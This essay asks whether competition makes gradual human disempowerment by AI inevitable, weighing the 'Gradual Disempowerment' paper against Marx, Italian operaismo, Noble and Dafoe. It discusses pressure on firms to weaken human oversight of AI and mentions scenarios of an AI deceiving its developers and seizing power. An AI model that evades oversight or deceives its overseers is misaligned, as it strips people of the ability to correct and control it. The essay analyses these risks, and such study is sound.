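# Worker resistance, the choice of technology and whether AI disempowerment is inevitable

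## The claim that competition makes AI disempowerment inevitable

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Nobody would need to plan this outcome, because it would result from firms, governments and consumers each choosing the option that works best for them. In better-known AI safety scenarios, by contrast, a system deceives its developers and seizes power, or a malicious person uses AI to build a weapon.

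Much of the hypothesis rests on competitive necessity, the claim that rivals who automate will displace any firm or state that declines to. If that holds without exception, the wishes of workers, managers and voters matter little, since whoever acts on them loses out. Some Marxists and labour historians give reasons to doubt this claim. Operaismo, an Italian Marxist current of the 1960s, treats workers' struggles as the main driver of capitalist development, and the American historian David Noble argued that manufacturers chose one form of machine-tool automation partly for the control it gave managers. These writers were not responding to a hypothesis about AI, so a critic has to assemble the objection from separate works. How far the objection applies depends on the exact form of the AI argument and on what people mean when they say a technology "could have been otherwise".

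### From dependence on people to loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) first asks why institutions serve people as well as they do. It calls economies, cultures and states "fairly aligned" because they mostly deliver what people want, and leaves open whether the results are just. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit dependence does more than explicit steering to keep institutions aligned, and that people underrate it because nobody has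 seen what happens without it. The closest real example may be the rentier state, which lives on revenue from oil or something similar and can be less responsive to its citizens.

AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI systems may come to do both. In that case, the paper argues, money will "by default" stop flowing mainly to workers, who will then matter less as consumers, taxpayers and strikers.

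Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, putting firms under pressure to hand over authority as well as tasks. Human oversight, the practical ability of people to see what an AI system does, judge it, correct it and stop it, takes time. Companies that keep it strict "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage" and may become uncompetitive. Firms also have other reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for staff but face few equivalents for software. And once people expect machines to take over a task, fewer learn it. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

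This part of the argument combines two decisions that a firm could make separately, replacing staff and relaxing oversight. An insurer might dismiss most of its claims clerks and still have a person check every large payment. Whether competition would also push it to drop those checks depends on how much they cost and how expensive errors are. A good argument that competition pushes firms to replace staff therefore doesn't establish that it pushes them to relax oversight.

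*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that government intervention may not prevent disempowerment, because when people lose influence over one system, they also lose it over others. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. If the state supports citizens who no longer earn, it gains economic leverage over them and no longer depends on their taxes.

The paper is best read as claiming that competition will probably lead to disempowerment unless there is a large, internationally coordinated effort to prevent it. The body of the paper is full of "likely", "could" and "by default". One sentence in the executive summary has no such hedge, saying that those who resist the pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". But the conclusion affirms that "it is currently possible to intervene", and the proposals include legal requirements for human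 oversight and taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues do expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms stand to gain by evading it, and they write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Showing that disempowerment is inevitable would require further claims that the paper does not make, namely that less oversight is always cheaper, that no customer or regulator rewards more of it, and that states can never change the rules together.

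### Marx's two explanations of machinery

The idea that competition forces employers to mechanise is much older than AI. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx divided the working day into the hours in which workers produce the equivalent of their wages and the remaining hours, in which they work unpaid for the employer. An employer can gain more unpaid labour by lengthening the day. Higher productivity can also increase unpaid labour by making the food, clothing and other goods that workers live on cheaper, so that fewer hours cover the wage. Marx called the extra unpaid labour gained this second way relative surplus value.

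Individual employers adopt labour-saving methods to gain a temporary advantage, not to lower the price of goods that workers buy. An employer who finds a way to make an article with less labour than usual can undercut the going price and still make an extra profit on each piece. The advantage lasts until rivals copy the method, which they have to do because they cannot go on selling at the old price. Marx calls this "a coercive law of competition". The step about firms in the AI argument has much the same structure, with time spent on oversight in place of time spent on production.

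In a later chapter of the same volume, Marx describes another motive. The machine competes with workers for their jobs, but it is also "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". He says one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 "for the sole purpose of supplying capital with weapons" against working-class revolts. He puts the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated much of the skilled spinner's work, at the head of these inventions. He also cites James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who testified that he had brought in self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' long strikes of 1851. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, wrote in 1835 that once capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

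If cost competition alone explained mechanisation, an employer with a docile workforce would mechanise as readily as one who faced strikes, given the same saving, and nobody would knowingly keep a machine that made worse goods for more money. The sociologist MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, relays such a case. In Chicago in the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic moulding machines into his farm-machinery works and had unskilled workers run them. The castings were inferior and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had broken the moulders' union. Price competition cannot explain why he bought the machines, though it may help explain why he abandoned them.

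Employers' motives for adopting machines are usually mixed. A strike led Nasmyth to introduce machines that then raised his profits, so a competitor without them would have been at a cost disadvantage even if his own workers never struck. *Chapter 12*, Cleaver's commentary on Marx's account of relative surplus value, describes a similar sequence in which capitalists first took over existing production methods and invested heavily in technology only later, partly under pressure from workers' struggles. A machine may therefore originate in conflict and spread through competition. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use Marx against the claim that competition makes automation necessary, because proof that one employer automated to weaken a union does not show that the others were free to hold back.

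In Marx's account, however, competition rewards the cheapest method, which need not be the most mechanised one. English employers left an American stone-breaking machine unused because they paid the labourers who did the work so little. Women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. When Parliament barred women and children under ten from the mines, the owners turned to machinery. Wages and laws therefore affected whether competition led employers to mechanise.

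### Marx as determinist and as critic of determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. MacKenzie splits it into two theses, and a full determinist must hold both. The first is that machines make history. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning it has no social causes.

Marx gave determinists their best slogan, "The handmill gives you society with the feudal lord", and added that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. This is poor history, as Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills because they could extract dues more easily at a central watermill. Marx's 1859 preface matters more. In it, he describes economic relations as "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of the forces of production, and says that revolution follows when those relations begin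 to hold the forces back. The passage is determinist if readers take "forces of production" to mean machinery and assume that machinery advances by itself.

MacKenzie doubts both assumptions. Marx counted workers' skill and knowledge among the forces of production, so on his account people make history at least as much as machines do. "Determine" can also mean setting limits without compelling any particular result.

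The stronger evidence is the order of events in *Capital*, where capitalism begins without new technology. Merchants employ impoverished spinners and weavers, who keep using the same kinds of wheel and loom, often at home. Employers then gather workers under one roof and split crafts into small operations, until a wire passes through 72 or even 92 pairs of hands to become a needle. Machinery comes last, and employers want it because they still depend on handicraft skill, which workers use to resist them. The labour process, meaning how work is organised, directed and carried out, changed because employers were pursuing profit within a particular relation to their workers, so on this reading social relations shaped the machine.

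MacKenzie questions Marx's history. Ure reported what employers hoped the self-acting mule would do, and the economic historian William Lazonick later found that it did much less. In Lancashire the adult male spinners kept their jobs on the new machines, built a strong union and won standard wage lists. MacKenzie also judged that detailed studies of particular inventions were still too rare in 1984 to support confident generalisation. He rejects the idea, common among Marx's followers, that employers always want the tightest control or always pursue deskilling, which means redesigning work so that it needs less skill and knowledge. Employers want control as a means to profit, but supervisors cost money, and a firm sometimes does better by giving its workers some latitude.

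This limits what a critic of inevitability can take from Marx. If employers select technology for profit, then technical change has social causes and the autonomy thesis is false. But a firm may find the technology just as hard to refuse, because competition for profit is itself a social relation that compels firms to act. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on firms and states having rivals, not on technology having a logic of its own.

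### Three meanings of "contingent"

MacKenzie recommends that historians look for contingency, meaning points at which "things could have been different", and then ask why people chose as they did. He warns that such points are hard to spot, because anyone defending a design has an interest in calling it technically necessary, and engineers who have always done something one way may stop seeing the alternatives. Another difficulty is that "contingent" can mean at least three things.

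Saying that a technology was not inevitable can mean that technical efficiency did not dictate its design. Noble's study of machine tools is the standard example. Record-playback automated a tool by recording a machinist's movements and replaying them, while numerical control ran it from coded instructions, usually written away from the shop floor. If both approaches were workable, efficiency alone does not explain why industry adopted numerical control. The evidence for such a claim comes from engineering records and trials.

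It can also mean that a single firm could have refused and survived. Testing this requires evidence about costs, prices and what happened to the firms that did refuse. Marx thought firms often lacked this freedom. In his chapter on the working day, he writes that overwork does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". He cites 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, which petitioned in 1863 for a law on child labour. They said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent the evils of the existing system. Mill owners in Blackburn did agree on shorter hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. The wealthier owners used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones, who then promised their workers money to campaign for a nine-hour day.

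Finally, it can mean that a society could collectively choose otherwise, which is what the potters were asking for. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and they had no practical effect. Inspectors enforced the Factory Acts that began in 1833. Employers evaded the rules for years by moving children between shifts, but after Parliament tightened the law in 1844, the twelve-hour day became general in the industries it covered.

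Some authorities went further and banned the ribbon loom outright. It let an untrained boy weave many ribbons at once, as many as 40 to 50 in its improved form. Leiden's council prohibited it after riots, Cologne followed in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. But the Dutch had permitted it under conditions from 1661, and it eventually came into use everywhere Marx mentions.

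These cases show that one kind of contingency implies little about the others. Whole territories refused the ribbon loom although nobody doubted that it was efficient. Parliament could refuse long hours on behalf of all the potters, though none of them could do so individually. Being free to choose a design also does not guarantee that a firm can refuse the alternative on its own, or that a government can refuse it for everyone. Suppose a bank could buy an AI system that lets staff inspect and reverse its lending decisions, and that this system is as accurate as one that does not. The engineers had a choice, but the bank might not survive if it took an hour to answer customers and its rivals took a second. A government might also be unable to hold all the banks to the slower system.

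Noble's comparison of two machine-tool designs is mainly relevant to how technology is designed, while the argument by Kulveit and colleagues mostly concerns how free single firms are and how hard it is to choose collectively. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes even when everyone is locally free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. Parliament could bind every pottery in Staffordshire at once, but no legislature can bind all the countries that build or use AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies will be the ones whose people have lost the most influence.

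## What operaismo says about struggle and technical change

Operaismo developed in Turin around *Quaderni Rossi* ("Red Notebooks"), a journal that the Socialist militant Raniero Panzieri co-founded in 1961. Italian industry was growing fast, and the left parties and unions had accepted an arrangement in which wages rose along with productivity. *From Technological Utopianism to the Theory of Unequal Development of Automation* (Pantić and Močnik, 2025) calls this the "productivist compromise". Panzieri thought it conceded too much, because it left employers to decide what counted as technical progress. Some of the writers who gathered around him said only that employers build their authority into machines, while the boldest said that workers' struggles set the pace of capitalist development as a whole.

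### Panzieri on machines that are not neutral

In *The capitalist use of machinery* (1961), Panzieri argued against Italian trade unionists on his own side. They had been debating new factory methods since the mid-1950s, and he thought they treated the methods as sound in themselves and objected only to how owners applied them. He took many of his examples from a 1957 book by S. Leonardi, who found a rational side even to Methods-Time Measurement, a system that sets a standard time for each small hand movement. Leonardi reasoned that a technician setting the times also has to study the methods.

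Panzieri argued that "capital has determined technological development", so capitalist machinery is not a "mere distortion" of a development that is rational in itself. He called the opposing view objectivism. Objectivists believe that technology has a rational core which capitalism distorts, so socialists can keep the methods and remove the owners.

Panzieri starts from Marx's account of machinery as a response to craftsmen's resistance, and stresses that machines also change how employers exercise authority. Workers can argue with a foreman who orders them to work faster, but when a machine sets the pace, the same demand looks like a technical requirement. Panzieri concludes that a manager's plan for the factory is a form of command even when it is technically competent, and that each advance in technology gives employers new ways to consolidate their power.

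Panzieri was just as suspicious of consultation. Large firms had begun to tell workers more about the production process, hoping to win their cooperation. He thought it impossible to say at what point such information stops stabilising management's power, and he wanted workers to control production, not just know about it.

If command is part of the machinery, a socialist government that took over the factories would take over the command as well. Yet in the essay Panzieri calls for a "socialist use of machines" and says that the automatic factory could put workers in charge of production. He may have meant that engineers should redesign the machines, or only that different people should decide how to run them. He worked mainly from Marx's text and studied no particular machine, so he could not show that engineers had rejected a workable alternative for the sake of control. Noble later looked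 for such evidence.

### Alquati's inquiry at Olivetti

Romano Alquati also wrote for the journal. In the summer of 1961, he and a small group of activists held discussions with about a hundred workers at Olivetti, as he recounts in *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti (1961)*. The company made typewriters and calculators at Ivrea, near Turin, and had launched a transistor computer in 1959. Outside the region, it had a reputation as a model employer.

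Alquati's method, which he called co-research, began with interviews. The activists then took the answers back to other workers for discussion, and some of the younger workers ran small studies of their own. People at Olivetti had little patience with ordinary sociology, which they said had flourished at the firm "by experimenting on us" as new work rhythms came in. Alquati wanted to organise the workers as well as learn from them. His account is useful for understanding how the work ran, but he didn't claim it was statistically representative, so it can't be used to judge how common a given attitude was.

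On the assembly lines, the conveyor did much of a manager's work. It carried parts between stations at a regular pace, which coordinated people doing different jobs and pulled the slower operations towards the speed of the fastest. Alquati reports that the pace increased month by month, and that supervisors mainly dealt with whatever the line failed to handle. This gives Panzieri's argument a concrete example, since the conveyor did direct people's work. But it also moved parts cheaply, and shop-floor testimony cannot establish which advantage its buyers had in mind.

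Alquati's best-known idea, published in 1963, is a distinction between control information and valorising information, which the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli explains in *The Labour of Information*. Management gathers control information to watch and direct workers, and Alquati regarded Olivetti's cybernetic equipment as an extension of the bureaucracy that gathered it. Valorising information ("valorising" is Marxist vocabulary for adding value) is the measurements, judgements and small decisions that workers make at the machine, which give the product its form and keep the machinery running properly. For example, a count of the calculators finished each hour would be control information, while an assembler who notices that a key sticks and corrects the fit is supplying valorising information.

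The distinction shows where workers have leverage, because no firm can write down every decision it depends on. It also shows what a firm has to record if it wants to automate. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, adds that Alquati described information stored in archives and information fixed in methods and machines, and argues that such codified knowledge prepared the ground for AI. On that view, workers' judgement protects them only until someone records it well enough for a machine to reproduce it. This connects Alquati's analysis to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which predicts that institutions will eventually stop depending on human thought.

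### Tronti's reversal and class composition

Mario Tronti went further than either of them. He left *Quaderni Rossi* and co-founded the journal *Classe Operaia* ("Working Class") in 1964. His 1966 book *Workers and Capital* codified operaismo's main propositions, according to Viewpoint Magazine's *The NEP of Classe Operaia* (2016).

The famous statement of his position is *Lenin In England* (Tronti, 1964), from the new journal's first issue. In it, Tronti admits that he and his colleagues had put capitalist development first and workers second, which he calls "a mistake". In advanced capitalism, he says, development "follows behind" working-class struggles, which set its pace. His example is the rebuilding of a unified world market. He attributes this less to firms' need for customers than to employers' need to control workers who, he believed, were already acting in similar ways across national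 borders. Pantić and Močnik find the same reversal applied to technology in his book, where employers respond to resistance with new machines and a new division of labour to break up workers' organisation.

Panzieri had already treated machinery as an answer to insubordinate craftsmen, so he and Tronti differed less over what happens than over who has the initiative. Panzieri thought employers have it, extending their command as technology advances, and that workers can escape that command only by demanding control of production. Tronti thought employers react to workers, and he put his hopes in workers' refusal to function as labour for capital more than in their running the factory. If Panzieri is right, employers who face no resistance will still favour machinery that increases their control, whereas Tronti's view implies that they have much less reason to change anything.

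Operaisti connected struggle to machinery through the concept of class composition, which the historian Steve Wright credits to Alquati. Sergio Bologna later divided the concept into technical composition, or how skills, tasks and machines arrange people in production, and political composition, or how those people organise and act together. Bologna's example, as Pantić and Močnik retell it, begins with skilled workers in the German machine industry. Their knowledge of production let them slow or stop it, and they led the workers' councils in the revolution of 1918. After the First World War, employers brought in assembly lines, which needed little skill and made each worker easy to replace. But the lines also gathered huge numbers of people with similar jobs under one roof, and a stoppage at one point could block the whole process. In the 1960s such "mass workers" struck throughout Italy.

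### A causal chain that could fail

Together, these texts describe a repeating sequence. Workers use their place in production to organise and disrupt the work. Employers respond by reorganising the work or installing machinery, which removes the old source of leverage and brings in a different workforce. The new workers find leverage of their own, and the conflict resumes. Classe Operaia's *Outline of a Pamphlet on FIAT* (1967) applies this sequence to the Turin car maker. It begins around 1900, when, by its account, struggles over the working day forced Italian employers to introduce machinery on a massive scale.

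In the same outline, the author acknowledges a serious gap in the evidence and explains that the waves of struggle at FIAT could not be matched to the technology of the time, as intended, because histories of the Turin workers' movement contained almost nothing about what the factory was like or what its workers did there. Operaisti therefore had a list of strikes from 1904 to 1966 at FIAT, one of the firms that mattered most to them, but no comparable record of its machines.

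Several kinds of finding would count against the sequence:

- Employers ordered the machinery before anyone had organised or threatened to.
- Plants with docile workforces automated as fast as strike-prone plants that had similar wages, products and access to equipment.
- The machinery left the most disruptive workers in place, as the self-acting mule largely did in Lancashire.
- The new workforce never recovered the ability to disrupt production, in which case the sequence would run once and stop.

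The first of these needs care, because an employer who expects trouble may automate before it comes.

Even a firm link between strikes and machinery would have two possible explanations. Strikes can raise wages, which makes machinery worth buying even for an employer who doesn't care about control. Mainstream economists would expect this. Operaismo's more distinctive prediction is that employers will also buy machinery to break up a troublesome group of workers, and will sometimes pay extra to do so, as McCormick did in Chicago. Distinguishing the two motives requires evidence about relative costs, or about what managers said to one another when deciding.

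### Operaismo among theories of automation

Pasquinelli delivered *Vectors for Workers* as a lecture in London in November 2025. He says a theory of automation should explain why machinery develops and why it takes one form rather than another. He sorts existing theories into four groups.

| Type of theory | What explains automation | What Pasquinelli examines in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standpoint | Social conflict, including workers' resistance | People who do small online tasks for AI and other platforms |
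| Labour | The division of labour, which machines imitate | Models that reproduce patterns in how people work |
| Metric | Ways of measuring work, which suggest ways to mechanise it | Statistical methods that came from intelligence testing |
| Value | Profit, which decides which inventions firms adopt | Income from monopolising knowledge collected worldwide |

Panzieri and Tronti appear among the standpoint theorists, and Alquati among the labour theorists because of his work on information. The groups' explanations can be compatible, and Pasquinelli wants to combine them. For instance, resistance might explain why an employer looked for a machine, while the existing division of labour explains what the machine does and expected profit explains why other firms bought it.

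The labour and metric explanations have the most historical support when applied to AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt drew on the statistics of mental testing when he devised the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in the 1950s. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, did much to create ImageNet, a dataset that researchers used in early deep learning.

The standpoint explanation is less well supported. Pasquinelli suggests, following the operaista philosopher Antonio Negri, that AI is "directed to neutralise" the aspirations of global protest movements and of a new class of knowledge workers. Establishing this would require evidence that developers or their customers turned to AI with that resistance in mind. Resistance by data workers and delivery riders today does not explain why companies started building the systems. He also argues that AI still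 depends on people because models deteriorate when developers train them on AI-generated material. The effect is real, but his claim that language models are already "increasingly struggling" because of it has not held up, as the models have improved greatly in the year since he spoke.

### Objections and replies

Critics of operaismo most often complain that it exaggerates what workers can initiate. *The Autumn and Fall of Italian Workerism* (2020), a critical history in the journal *Catalyst*, calls operaismo's focus on the assembly line "caricatural". Tronti wrote that factory struggles had "perhaps" made more revolutionary history than all the revolutions of colonised peoples, a claim that is hard to defend even with that qualification. His own commitment faded quickly, and by 1968 he was a subdued member of the Communist Party. By 1973 Negri and his comrades were looking for rebellion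 outside the factory.

Operaismo correctly anticipated the unrest that peaked in the "Hot Autumn" of 1969, and Alquati later described himself as almost alone in predicting that workers would return to offensive struggle. But predicting strikes correctly is not evidence about why employers adopt machinery. Alquati's own account of 1961 also gives employers much of the initiative. FIAT rallied other employers around itself, Pirelli's workers went back "with their heads bowed", and the movement failed to take hold in the biggest firms. This objection seems to succeed against Tronti's general claim, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that employers sometimes automate in reaction to what workers do.

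Tronti's version is also hard to refute, because it can absorb almost any evidence. He lists "organised passivity" among the forms of struggle and dismisses workers' apparent acceptance of the system as a "bourgeois" appearance, so both strikes and their absence confirm the theory. He wavers over whether facts matter. In one passage he says his thesis needs a solid grounding in "material, historical fact", and in another that the workers' viewpoint must leap beyond "all the empirical evidence" that timid intellectuals demand.

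Pantić and Močnik make a related criticism of Negri, who announced in the 1970s that a new figure, the "social worker", would replace the factory worker as the leading force. They object that he never explained who these workers were or how they would lead everyone else. They quote Riccardo Bellofiore and Massimiliano Tomba, who wrote that Negri refers to concrete events only to "validate a purpose-built philosophy of history".

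Negri (2022), in *Marx in Movement*, denies that workerist writers saw working-class victory as necessary or imminent. But Tronti's article calls the revolutionary process "assured". Even a theory that makes no prophecies can fit whatever has already happened. A better reply is to drop the general claim and ask about a particular machine in a particular plant, where records could show that the sequence did not occur.

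Operaisti also say little about competition between firms, on which the gradual disempowerment argument depends. Pantić and Močnik want to bring it back into the analysis. They build on Marx's point that cheap labour can keep machines out and conclude that automation spreads unevenly. Workers displaced by machines in one industry look for jobs in others, which holds down wages there and removes much of the reason to mechanise. They cite Jason E. Smith's finding that 94% of new American jobs since 2000 have been in categories such as education, health care, restaurants and retail. Smith argues that cheap labour and the need for personal contact have limited automation in these jobs. Differences in militancy do not obviously explain the pattern. Smith also thinks that these workplaces are too scattered for effective collective resistance. If they remain so, this is the fourth of the failures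 listed above.

Panzieri and Alquati were writing about firms with few rivals. Panzieri stressed that large companies had extended their planning from the factory to the market, and Alquati described small suppliers around Turin as effectively departments of the large firms. Such companies had some freedom to choose machinery for reasons other than price. Where competition is stronger, conflict with workers may still influence which jobs an employer tries to automate first, but operaismo alone cannot show that competing firms could have done without the new machinery.

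### Whether resistance hastens automation

If operaismo is right that struggle drives technical change, workers who resist AI would be giving employers another reason to adopt it. Pasquinelli accepts this. He writes that workers' resistance raises the cost of labour and so forces employers to develop new automation technologies "such as AI", although he expects displaced workers to move into new jobs in the long run. The early operaisti saw this danger too. Tronti warned that the choices workers impose on capital "run the risk of giving strength to capital". Alquati thought the agreements that ended the 1961 strikes had sped up adjustments employers were already making.

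Operaismo is awkward to use against the claim that AI disempowerment is inevitable, because operaisti, like determinists, hold that the machines come. They differ from determinists in attributing the machines to workers' struggles rather than to advances in technology.

Operaisti could accept the problem because they expected every defeat to produce a new workforce with new leverage, as when the assembly line undermined the skilled mechanics and created the mass worker. AI might break this pattern. If AI systems can take over the new tasks as well as the old ones, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, resistance could speed up replacement and leave nobody in a position to resist the next time.

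Resistance need not hasten automation. A strike can do so only if the employer can get an affordable machine that does the work and the workers cannot block it. Employers can also respond without replacing people with machines. Pantić and Močnik report from Negri's analysis that firms responded to the spread of the mass workers' strikes through Italy by subcontracting work and moving labour-intensive operations elsewhere in the country and abroad.

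The effect on automation also depends on what workers ask for. A pay rise increases the return on replacing them. A right to decide how the firm uses a machine has a less predictable effect, because it can rule out some kinds of automation but can also persuade the owners to invest elsewhere. Panzieri made a similar distinction for different reasons. He thought higher wages alone would bring workers only "chains of brighter gold", and that they should fight for control over production. If he was right to separate the two demands, statistics that count every strike alike may hide opposite effects, with disputes over pay speeding up automation and disputes over the machines slowing it down.

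## When competition leaves room for choice

Operaisti wrote little about rivalry between firms, so we cannot tell from their work whether an employer who dislikes a machine can choose not to use it. Economic theory is more useful here. Marx gave a numerical example in which one employer introduces a new method and competition forces the others to adopt it, and his figures also show what this compulsion depends on.

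### An innovator and the rivals who follow

In the example, a worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment and sells for a shilling, or 12 pence. The day's wage is five shillings, which leaves the employer one shilling. One employer then finds a way for a worker to make 24 articles in the same time. Marx puts the value of each article under the new method at ninepence, counting all the labour in it, paid and unpaid. The employer could still charge a shilling, but he has twice as many articles to sell, so in Marx's account he cuts the price to tenpence to find enough buyers.

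| One worker's day | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials and equipment | Wage | Left for the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old method, before the change | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| New method, innovator only | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Old method, after the price cut | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| New method, all employers | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

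The first two rows come from Marx, and the other two follow from his figures if the wage stays the same. An employer who keeps the old method loses a shilling a day on each worker, and would lose money at any price below elevenpence. Once everyone has copied the innovator, the price settles at ninepence and employers make the same profit as they did at the start, a shilling a day on each worker. They still had to switch, because keeping the old method would have meant a loss.

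All this depends on the price falling. Suppose the innovator employs ten people. If he sells at tenpence, he makes a profit of 30 shillings a day. If he dismissed five of them, made the same 120 articles as before and kept charging a shilling, he would make 35. His rivals would then feel no pressure. Pressure would begin when a second or third employer acquired the method and they started undercutting one another.

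### The determinist case

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, extends this kind of reasoning from firms to societies. He restated his position in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his view, a society can ignore a new technology only until another society uses it to gain wealth or power. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to the society that did.

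The pressure can shape decisions without a war or a bankruptcy, because people anticipate these outcomes. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from a crash that it fails. A government may likewise modernise its army because it can imagine losing. Historians may therefore struggle to identify free choices in company archives, since managers may have absorbed the pressure long before they met to make a decision. Dafoe notes that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find regular patterns, and he thinks each group may be right at its own scale.

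Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa rulers, the country restricted firearms and wanted little to do with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. That was still a long time, though Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had made Japan hard to invade. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

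*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes a more deterministic view. The essay, written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. It points out that inventions tend to arrive once their prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and a bureaucracy that collected taxes. Attempts to hold back useful technologies have often failed. Britain banned the export of industrial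 machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

The essay makes a simpler argument about AI itself. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues conclude that systems that replace workers will outcompete those that assist them, and that any nation that refuses AI will "quickly fall far behind the rest of the world".

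This last argument is the strongest because it gives a reason to expect a large and growing cost difference. The evidence from simultaneous invention is less relevant. If two people find the same smelting process, that suggests somebody would have found it anyway, but we can't infer from this who will run the smelter or whether an inspector can shut it down.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating" the use of a powerful technology may be possible, and that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price. They use the second point to explain the heavy regulation of nuclear energy. Both points matter for human oversight, because an AI system under close oversight competes mainly with similar systems under less of it. If the two are close in cost and quality, the essay's test implies that governments could restrict the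 less supervised kind. A manager could inspect 20 of the thousand rooms without bringing back the old bottleneck, but having to approve every movement of every robot would bring it back.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Dafoe considers this idea important, since much of AI safety research depends on it, but he doubts that it is easy to carry out. Someone has to identify two viable technical paths and then predict where each would lead.

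Marx's reasoning does not lead to full automation either. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era*, agrees that firms adopt AI to gain an advantage over competitors. But Liu, like Pantić and Močnik, thinks the low pay of displaced workers holds automation back. Low pay would stop having this effect if AI could do the work for less than a person needs to live on.

### How competition can select the less efficient technique

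Barnett and colleagues believe that societies converge because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Dafoe's argument rests on a weaker assumption, that selection favours whatever brings in resources. A technique can waste materials and still be more profitable if it lets the employer pay workers less.

The economist Stephen Marglin made an argument of this kind in 1974 about the origins of hierarchy in capitalist production. Tinel (2013), in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour*, describes it as a "divide and conquer" hypothesis, in which monopolising knowledge of production plays a major role. In Marglin's account, a worker who knows only one step in making a product cannot easily start a business alone, so dividing the work secures the employer's position even if it adds nothing to output. Critics say Marglin misreads the history and that factories spread because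 a central power source and machinery made them more productive.

The logic can hold even if Marglin was wrong about early factories. Suppose a firm makes goods worth 200, and its workers could earn a total of 30 in other jobs. The firm can use either of two techniques that need the same amount of labour. Technique R depends on knowledge that only its workers have, so they can hold out for high wages. Technique N needs more expensive equipment but makes the workers easy to replace.

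| | Technique R | Technique N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of output | 200 | 200 |
| Materials and machines | 90 | 105 |
| Wages | 60 | 35 |
| Profit | 50 | 60 |
| Workers' gain over other jobs | 30 | 5 |
| Total surplus (profit plus workers' gain) | 80 | 65 |

N uses 15 more in materials and machines than R, so it is less efficient. But it also cuts wages by 25, which leaves the owner 10 better off. If several firms adopt N and competition pushes the value of the output down to 145, they still make a profit of 5. A firm using R loses 5, even if its owner knows that R is less wasteful and prefers to work with skilled people.

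A technology can therefore be political in origin and still be something each firm has to adopt. N's whole advantage over R comes from weakening the workers, and that advantage drives firms that use R out of business.

Both sides could gain from a bargain. If the workers accepted 45 under R, the owner would make 65 and the workers would still get 15 more than in other jobs, so everyone would prefer this to N. Any wage between 35 and 50 would leave neither side worse off than under N. But once the owner has built the plant around R, the workers are again hard to replace and can go back to asking for 60. A union that signs a long contract might be able to promise credibly not to do this, but workers bargaining one by one probably couldn't.

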